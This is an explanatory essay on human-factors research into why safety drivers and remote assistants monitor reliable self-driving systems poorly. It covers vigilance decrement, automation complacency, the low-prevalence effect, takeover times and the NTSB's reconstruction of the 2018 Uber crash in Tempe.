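# Can a human backup stay effective when the AI is right almost all the time? The record from self-driving cars

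## Why a more reliable machine is harder to supervise

A self-driving car can do all the driving itself, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. During testing, an employee of the company that builds the car sits behind the wheel and takes over when the system goes wrong. Once that employee is gone, staff in an operations centre help the car when it gets stuck. A human backup, or human fallback, is anyone with the duty of preventing or limiting harm when an automated system fails. As the system improves, the backup has less and less to do, and there are good reasons to think that people with very little to do become worse at the job.

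### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. The standard, usually called J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (a machine that can drive wherever a typical human driver reasonably could). The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, so a human driver has to watch throughout and handle the rest. SAE calls this partial driving automation. Its everyday name is driver assistance, but SAE reserves that term for Level 1, where the machine steers or controls speed but not both.

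From Level 3 upwards the machine is an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only within set limits of place, weather or speed. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over when the ADS requests it. At Levels 4 and 5 the ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. This is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights on would count, and stopping in the lane can too. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stopped car may still pose an unacceptable risk. In earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban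 road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged that response unsafe under their assumptions.

A safety driver is a trained employee who watches the ADS in a test vehicle and takes over when needed. A system designed for Level 4 is still classified as Level 4 when a safety driver is present, even though that person has much the same job as someone using a Level 2 system.

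When nobody is at the wheel, a person has to help over a wireless link. In remote assistance, that person gives the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the ADS still does all of the driving. One of SAE's examples is an object in the lane that appears too large to drive over. The car stops, and a remote assistant sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person brakes, steers or accelerates in real time and can overrule the ADS. The British standards body BSI (2023) draws a sharper boundary by excluding any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and found that writers use one term for different tasks and different terms for the same task.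 Some writers add a category called remote intervention for acts such as ordering a safe stop, which are neither advice nor driving.

These definitions all describe who is supposed to do what. SAE International says a level expresses the manufacturer's design intent, not measured performance. Under its definitions, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the "fallback-ready user". This is reasonable for classification but provides no assurance of safety. A backup is nominal if the person holds the duty but could not, or predictably would not, carry it out in time. A job title doesn't show whether a company's backup is nominal or effective.

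### Three jobs under one name

People use "human backup" for at least three jobs, and they fail in different ways.

Safety drivers and people using Level 2 systems have to watch continuously. No alarm sounds when the machine makes a mistake, so they have to notice it themselves, understand it and act, often within a few seconds. Whether they can do this in time depends on where their attention is when the mistake happens.

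Level 3 users and remote assistants must respond when the system requests help. SAE distinguishes this from monitoring by noting that a person can notice a fire alarm without having monitored it. The user or assistant only needs to be receptive, meaning able to turn their attention reliably to the request when it comes. This removes most of the burden of vigilance, but the system has to detect when it needs help. If an ADS misreads a scene and registers no difficulty, it sends no request, and even alert remote assistants cannot help a pedestrian the car has failed to detect.

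Managing the aftermath begins once the car has stopped or crashed. Fleet staff deal with the emergency, talk to police and firefighters, and arrange for someone to move the vehicle. They act too late to prevent the first impact, but they can limit further harm, for instance by making sure that a car with somebody trapped beneath it does not move.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that good automation undermines its human backup is much older than self-driving cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

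She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets these tasks regardless of whether people are good at them. The tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Skill fades without use, which makes taking over hard. An experienced plant operator moves the process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that years of experience may no longer count for much once an operator has spent a long time only watching the automation do the work. Knowledge fades too, since people recall most readily what they use often. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that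 manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. And because a takeover almost always happens when something has already gone wrong, it demands more skill than usual from a person who probably has less.

Bainbridge also argues, citing vigilance studies from around 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Problems must therefore trigger an automatic alarm, but someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also considers raising the rate of events artificially, but warns against doing it by making the computer fail more often, because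 the operator would stop trusting it.

Even a fully attentive operator would face another problem. The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they want the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, there is little reason to think it is good enough to approve them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concludes. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

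Not all of this applies equally to cars. Checking the machine's decisions is easier on the road, because a competent driver can see that a car is heading for a pedestrian without following its computations. Skill fade is probably a modest problem for a safety driver who still drives home every evening. Timing is a bigger problem, because many driving failures are over in seconds. Bainbridge thinks manual shutdown is workable where the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is not possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the process.

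### The arithmetic of a two-part system

A little algebra shows how much depends on the person. Let F be the rate of dangerous machine failures per mile, and let c be the catch rate, the share of those failures that the human backup corrects in time. The rate of failures that nobody corrects, U, is then

U = F × (1 − c)

Engineers improve the machine by lowering F. If c stayed constant, halving F would also halve U. But c may fall as failures become rarer. The following figures are invented to show the effect.

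| Stage of development | Miles per dangerous failure | Catch rate | Miles per uncorrected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10,000 | 99% | 1,000,000 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 80% | 500,000 |
| Late | 1,000,000 | 50% | 2,000,000 |

The machine becomes 100 times better between the early and late stages, but the pair becomes only twice as safe. If the person had still caught 99% of failures, the late pair would have gone 100 million miles between uncorrected failures. The middle row is more alarming. The machine is ten times better than at the start, but the pair is twice as dangerous because the person misses 20% of failures instead of 1%.

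The pair becomes less safe only when the miss rate, 1 − c, grows by a larger factor than F shrinks. If the catch rate starts at 99%, a machine ten times better makes the pair less safe only if that rate drops below 90%. A machine 100 times better cannot make the pair less safe, even if the person catches nothing. So a machine that is harder to supervise is not necessarily more dangerous. With these numbers, the late machine with nobody watching would be exactly as safe as the early machine with an excellent safety driver.

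At an average of 30 mph, a million miles takes about 33,000 hours to drive. A monitor working 2,000 hours a year would therefore go about 17 years between dangerous failures at the late stage, compared with about two months at the early stage. A company employing 500 such monitors at the late stage would still record a dangerous failure roughly every 12 days, so its managers would see them regularly. But in nearly every case, the monitor on duty would be facing one for the first time.

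### The safety driver as an imperfect filter

This reasoning about road tests draws heavily on *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Beth Osyk. They treat the safety driver as an imperfect filter: how many of the machine's failures get through depends on how often it fails and how well the driver catches failures at that rate. They therefore argue that a company's safety case, the structured argument that its testing is acceptably safe, must show three things: the driver is alert and able to respond in time, the driver's response manages the failure adequately, and the machine's failures are of a kind and frequency that a human can supervise, which companies cannot ensure by hiring better people.

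Koopman and Osyk expect the danger to peak in the middle of development. A car that tries to leave the road every few seconds is not fit for public streets, and its supervisor should end the test. A car that fails moderately often keeps its supervisor attentive, so the main risks are clumsy responses and fatigue. When failures become infrequent, the supervisor's attention drifts while the car still fails too often to be safe alone. They call this stage the "valley of degraded supervision". Beyond it, failures are so rare that even a fairly disengaged supervisor may be enough, particularly if the car can detect most of its own faults and give warning. They recommend putting more effort into keeping supervisors vigilant and trained as the technology goes from immature to moderately mature, even though it is tempting to relax supervision as the car becomes more reliable.

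Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical. One assumes better supervision and the other worse, and only the one with worse supervision dips below the safety of an ordinary human driver. Whether a real test programme has a valley, and how deep it is, depends on how fast the catch rate falls. Experiments on watching for rare signals give reason to expect some fall, but neither the formula nor a single crash, such as the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, can establish its size.

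The simple formula also leaves out several things. It counts every failure as either caught or missed, but a driver who brakes late may still turn a death into an injury. It omits harm that the backup causes, such as a needless swerve or a sudden stop in front of a following truck. It uses one catch rate for failures that give ten seconds' warning and failures that give one, although the two rates must differ greatly. Engineers also tend to fix the failures they see most, so the remaining ones may be of a different kind, either easier for a person to spot or much harder. Darkness and glare, for instance, can keep both a camera and a driver from seeing a hazard.

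For a backup who answers requests, the catch rate is the share of dangerous failures in which the machine asks for help in time, multiplied by the share of those requests that the person answers correctly and soon enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff answer 99% of these requests correctly and soon enough, but the car asks in time in only 60% of dangerous failures. The catch rate is then about 59%, and perfect answers from the staff would raise it only to 60%.

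Finally, c is hard to measure where it matters most. Distinguishing a 50% catch rate from an 80% one takes dozens of dangerous failures, which at the late stage in the table means tens of millions of miles. Also, when the person catches a failure, no crash occurs, so somebody has to judge whether there would have been one if the person had done nothing.

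## Experiments on people watching for rare failures

It is easier to measure how often people catch failures in a laboratory than on the road, because researchers can choose when the machine fails and repeat the same failure for dozens of people. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s. The results show that people often monitor badly, and that any of several weaknesses can make them miss the same failure.

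### Attention over time

During the Second World War, radar operators in British aircraft were overlooking German submarines that showed up on their screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943. As a stand-in for the radar screen, he built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved in small regular jumps and, about 12 times in half an hour, jumped twice the usual distance. Participants watched for two hours and reported every double jump they saw. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that accuracy fell by about 10% within the first half hour and then more gradually for the rest of the session.

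People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. But the signals in these studies appear much more often than a self-driving car fails. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that show detection declining, all at roughly 30 signals an hour.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. Although a road is more interesting to look at than a clock face, their detection still dropped steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also rated the work as demanding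 and stressful. In a follow-up by researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech, the ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019).

Mackworth's curve flattened after its early drop, so the 40-minute decline can't be extended in a straight line across a working day. But the early drop does mean that even a fresh and willing monitor misses more by the end of the first half hour, which is roughly the limit Bainbridge gave.

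### Trust in a machine that works

Mackworth's subjects watched the clock without help from a machine. A safety driver shares the job with a machine that usually does it well, which gives the driver a reason to check less. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation impairs performance. In two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the share of malfunctions it detected stayed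 constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those with the changing one.

The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady condition included a routine that was consistently mediocre. The result therefore does not show simply that people monitor better machines less well. Perhaps people check less once they believe they know what a machine will do, and they can form that belief about any machine that performs consistently, whether well or badly.

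When Parasuraman and his co-authors took away the tracking and fuel tasks, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that complacency is largely a matter of how people divide their attention. Someone with three jobs neglects the one that a machine seems to be handling. The result may not apply to safety drivers, because Greenlee's participants also had nothing to do but watch and still got worse. The tasks differed in many ways, and a malfunction on an instrument panel may simply be easier to recognise than a developing hazard in traffic.

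In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the task more like a real backup's by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Among people who were also doing other tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. Researchers now use the term "first-failure effect" for a very poor response to the first failure after a period of perfect operation. Most people monitoring a mature self-driving system would likewise be facing their first dangerous failure when one occurred.

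### When the target is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have not been watching for long. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did.

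*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested the same idea with real driving footage. Licensed drivers aged 20 to 35, recruited online, watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. After each clip they said whether it contained a hazard, such as a braking car or an animal in the road, and learned whether they were right. In one experiment, with 16 people, hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. In a second, with 32 people, the rates were 10% and 1%.

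| Clips containing a hazard | Share of hazards missed | Missed hazards per 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 91 |
| 10% | 36.6% | 37 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 16 |
| 1% | 56.9% | 6 |

The bottom row is based on only five hazards per person, so one miss changes a person's score by 20 percentage points. Even so, 54 of the 64 people in the experiments with full feedback missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rarer.

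Two quantities from signal detection theory help to explain what changed. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell hazards from ordinary scenes. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. With the hit rate as the share of hazards reported, and the false-alarm rate as the share of harmless clips reported as hazards,

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

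where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. When hazards went from 50% of clips to 4%, sensitivity barely moved (2.31 and 2.53, not a significant difference), but the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. People could see hazards as well as before and had become more reluctant to report them.

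Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a hazard is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, because most alarms will be false when hazards are rare. For a safety driver, however, a needless stop is usually much less serious than a collision. Kosovicheva and colleagues told half of the 32 participants about the effect and urged them to look for the rare hazards, but this had no significant benefit.

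Feedback made much more difference. When participants were no longer told after each clip whether they had been right, they missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, so the effect of rarity nearly disappeared. With feedback, they had apparently been learning from their false alarms. Drivers get some feedback like this when they brake and then see that they didn't need to. But a safety driver who takes over early often never finds out whether the car would have handled the situation, so it is not obvious which version of the experiment is closer to the job.

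Fleck and Mitroff (2007) raised a more basic objection in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. They argued that many misses are hasty key presses, because people who seldom see a target get used to answering quickly, and that people miss fewer targets when they can correct their answers. To test this, Kosovicheva and her co-authors let another group change their answers, but these people still missed 34.1% of rare hazards, compared with 18.0% of common ones. In Song and Wolfe's *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (2024), participants at every level of danger were less likely to report a hazard when hazards were rare, although the effect was much smaller without feedback.

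The last column of the table shows no sign of Koopman and Osyk's "valley of degraded supervision", the stage at which a better machine may bring more danger. Hazards became 10 times rarer between the 10% and 1% conditions, while the miss rate rose by a factor of only about 1.6, so the total number of missed hazards fell. This is weak reassurance, because these participants missed 18% of hazards even under the best conditions, and a miss rate that starts at 18% cannot grow more than about fivefold. The miss rate of a safety driver who starts by missing 1% could grow by a much larger factor.

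Results from a baggage-screening game suggest that detection can fall sharply when items are very rare. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The miss rate was about nine times as high for items that were more than six times rarer. Whether the miss rate rose faster than the items became rarer depends on exactly how common the more common items were.

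### Four ways to miss a failure

People perform badly when they have been on watch for a long time, when they trust the machine, and when failures are rare. How they fail in the last few seconds before a crash is a separate question, with at least four possible answers. The person may be looking away, may look at the hazard without noticing it, may notice it but expect the machine to cope, or may try to act but regain control too slowly.

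Looking away is the simplest way to miss a failure, and probably a common one. *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards*, a conference study that tracked drivers' eyes, found that distracted drivers had never looked at about two-thirds of the hazards they missed. Long lapses also occur when the experimenter provides no distraction. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) told 30 people to supervise a Volvo that drove itself round a test track for half an hour, but gave them no reminders. Eleven took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when an obstacle appeared, and the car braked by itself.

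Looking without noticing is harder to establish, because the direction of a person's gaze doesn't show what they took in. The eye-tracking study found these errors too, and they became more frequent under distraction. *Did you look at the moose?*, another small conference study, found them rarer than looking too late or not looking at all. The low-prevalence effect may partly belong in this category, because a driver with a raised criterion sees something but doesn't class it as a hazard, and an observer can't easily distinguish that from not noticing it.

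Victor and his co-authors, all Volvo Cars employees, provide the main evidence that some drivers notice a hazard but wait for the car to respond. Their 106 participants across three experiments were also Volvo employees, but none worked on driving automation or as a test driver. The car followed a lead vehicle at about 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead vehicle swerved, revealing a balloon car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds before the participant's car would hit it. The object had also been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds ahead.

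For 76 of the participants, the car did not brake. Their instructions stressed that they were responsible, and the car reminded them when they looked away for too long. Sixty had also had half an hour of training, which told them plainly that the system did not detect objects on the road. The reminders kept their eyes forward, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle. Reminders to hold the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 people who received them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 trained participants who did not receive them. In an interview afterwards, one driver described being about to steer away from the bag but not doing so, "because I thought the car would steer away".

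The participants who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.24 out of 7 on average, and the others at 3.84. But they gave these ratings after the event, so those who hit the bag may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't acted. Some also said that they knew it was a controlled test and that hitting the target was probably harmless.

Misplaced trust also overlapped with looking away. Victor and colleagues describe the drivers as crashing with their eyes on the obstacle, but 38% of the 16 who crashed in the final experiment had glanced off the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. The clearest cases of misplaced trust are five people from the previous experiment who watched the road for all of the last five seconds and still drove into the bag. Nobody drove the course manually, so there is no way to tell how many people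 would have hit the bag in an ordinary car with three seconds' warning, or how much of the 28% crash rate was due to automation.

In the same experiment, the car had drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing about it. So one visible failure was not enough to keep every driver alert for the next. Either the drivers did not connect drifting with failing to respond to obstacles, or 15 minutes of good driving had restored their trust.

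### How long it takes to regain control

A driver who looks, notices and decides to act still needs time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers in cars that ask the driver to resume control. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. Across 520 cases that Zhang and colleagues had collected from earlier research, the mean was 2.72 seconds, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 2.72 seconds, a car travels about 36 metres at 30 mph and about 85 metres at 70 mph.

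The problem is worse than the averages suggest, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Times also vary with conditions. In one urgent scenario by Körber and colleagues, which the review includes, young drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Giving drivers more notice generally improves the takeover, but Liang and colleagues conclude that unnecessarily long notice makes results worse. One danger is that drivers treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

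All of these times are measured from an alarm. Safety drivers and users of Level 2 systems usually face what researchers call silent failures, in which the machine makes a mistake without warning, so they need time to notice the mistake as well as time to take over. A driver who needed the average 2.72 seconds to respond would have only about 0.3 of Victor's three seconds left to notice the mistake, although most of the participants did respond in time.

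In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied how drivers respond when automated steering fails without an alarm. Drivers' response times and steering corrections depended on how severe the failure was and how much other mental work they were doing. The researchers used these results to build a model that accounts for variation between drivers and in the same driver from one occasion to another. It predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper on Level 2 driving, describes experiments in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually, and in which drivers busy with another task strayed further from their lane.

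Takeover time is "informative but incomplete", according to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a Level 3 study, because a driver may turn the wheel promptly and still produce a poorly coordinated manoeuvre. One reason may be that people who steer constantly match small movements of the wheel to what they see, and automatic steering interrupts this. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) describes an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers, but were less stable once they took the wheel and came closer to a collision.

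### From the laboratory to the road

Some features of these experiments probably make people perform worse than a professional safety driver would. The most important is the lack of danger. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), the same participants reported much less trust in the automation on a high-risk drive (3.77 on average) than on a low-risk one (5.72). People whose own lives are at stake may well watch more closely than people in a simulator. The miss rates in the table also come from single glimpses of a third of a second, with no chance to look again, so they should not be applied to real driving.

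The participants' lack of training points the same way, but perhaps not by much. Safety drivers train for the job and do it for a living, and a half-hour class for Volvo employees with other jobs is a poor imitation of that. Against this, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites findings that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to the low-prevalence effect as well. It calls the effect stubborn and hard to mitigate. (Probe trials are targets that an experimenter inserts on purpose, a form of planted failure.)

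Takeovers are faster in real cars than in experiments. Liang and his co-authors calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the figure from the research literature. They attribute the gap to the difference between simulators and real cars, but there are other possible reasons. The manufacturers' drivers were presumably trained test drivers, and many of the takeovers may have been easy. A list of completed takeovers also leaves out every time a driver should have taken over but did not. It can therefore show that trained people respond quickly when they do respond, but not how often they catch a failure.

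Other features make the laboratory results too hopeful. Participants know that they are in an experiment and usually guess that something is going to happen. Victor's had two researchers in the car with them. Greenlee's were explicitly told to look for hazards, and hazards then appeared. A session of 30 or 40 minutes is also far too short to build the confidence that comes from months of uneventful driving. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), a hidden person in the back seat simulated the automation, and after only a couple of hours on public roads most participants let the car swerve around a sudden hazard without intervening. The car handled the hazard, so they were right not to intervene, but nobody could have told from their behaviour beforehand whether they would have stepped in if it had failed.

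These experiments differ most from real driving in how often failures occur. The Volvo on the test track went about 35 kilometres (22 miles) before it failed to brake for an obstacle, while even the early-stage machine in the previous section's invented table went 10,000 miles between dangerous failures. The rarest road hazards that Kosovicheva's participants faced still came five times in half an hour. Targets can be much rarer in real searches, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their share well below 1% of cases in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Since people in these experiments missed more as targets became rarer, ignoring this difference would probably lead us to overestimate the human backup. We don't know by how much, because none of these experiments gave anyone a thousand hours of faultless driving before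 the car made its first mistake.

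## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old safety driver for Uber, had months of practice supervising a self-driving car before it made a fatal mistake. On the evening of Sunday 18 March 2018, she was alone in a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own ADS, on her second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. the car struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. Herzberg died at the scene. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, this was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle.

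The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but does not assign blame or legal liability. Because Uber recorded the car's sensor data and filmed the cabin, investigators could reconstruct what the software calculated and where the safety driver was looking.

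### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that type of object (a vehicle, for instance, normally continues along its lane). Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. It was also not programmed to account for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from the person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

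| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
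| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the ADS |

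Herzberg was walking across the road, but each time the system reclassified her, it erased the record of her movement. The car slowed by a few miles per hour before the crash only because it was going to turn right at the next junction.

The software registered an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, which also gave the safety driver a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. But the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would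 not brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so the design left that to the driver too.

Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum force allowed, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would also have come very late, since even the quick takeovers that manufacturers reported took nearly that long on average. The car had already lost much more time. For about four seconds, it drove at nearly 45 mph toward an object it could not classify consistently, without slowing down for it or warning Vasquez. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for jaywalking. In Uber's own simulation, the revised version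 braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

On the night, however, the failure was silent, and Herzberg's life depended on Vasquez seeing her.

### Where the safety driver was looking

About 15 minutes before the drive began, the cabin camera filmed Vasquez taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. Police obtained records showing that her account streamed a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers all 39 minutes the car was on public roads. The car was moving for 31.5 of those minutes, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

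In roughly the last three minutes before impact, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and ended about one second before impact, so she was looking down for nearly all of the time in which she could have acted.

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet Uber's safety drivers used to log events. The tablet's data show that she was not using it. According to *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation by the human-factors consultant Marc Green, she has also said that she was using Slack, a messaging application, for work. The streaming records show that a programme was playing but cannot prove that she was watching it at any given moment. However, the camera footage shows that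 she was not watching the road.

Vasquez reacted quickly once she looked up, turning the wheel about a second later. The alert had sounded only 0.18 seconds before she turned it, so she was probably reacting to what she saw. She had also responded promptly to an alarm about 19 minutes before the crash. When the ADS signalled that it was disengaging, she took control within three seconds, logged the event and switched the system back on. She could respond to an alarm, but this failure required continuous monitoring, which she was not doing. Alarms like the earlier one may have encouraged her to think that the car would alert her whenever she needed to take over, but they covered problems such as faulty sensors and the edge of the mapped area, and could not cover a pedestrian whom the software had misread.

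### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

The NTSB also worked out how much time a driver watching the road would have had. When the radar detected Herzberg, the car was at the end of a long curve and about to come out from under an overpass. Drivers in a curve mostly look along their own lane, so even an attentive one might not have noticed her yet. The car reached the straight part of the road 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit her. She had just entered the left through lane, where a driver scanning a straight road would normally look.

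Tempe police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The investigators calculated that a driver could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. They rounded these limits to a range of 2 to 4 seconds and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

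The estimate looks cautious. The investigators seem to have subtracted the time needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. If we use distances instead, the car needed about 72 feet to stop, which left about 170 feet of the straight in which to notice and react. At nearly 45 mph, that is about 2.6 seconds, or 4.2 seconds counting from the first detection. Even full braking that began one second before impact would have cut the speed to roughly 13 mph, assuming the brakes took hold at once.

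All of this depends on whether the driver could have seen Herzberg, who was wearing a dark coat and whose bicycle had no side reflectors. In the video from the car's forward cameras, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video, and that the streetlamps gave enough light to follow a pedestrian's movements. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same SUV could see a colleague in similar clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That test was too easy to settle the question, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

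Green thinks the NTSB was wrong about this. He argues that many or most drivers of ordinary cars would have hit Herzberg, because the light was poor, her clothes and bicycle were dark, and she came from the side at a place where drivers do not expect pedestrians. He adds that supervising a reliable machine would have slowed their reactions further. He concludes that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome".

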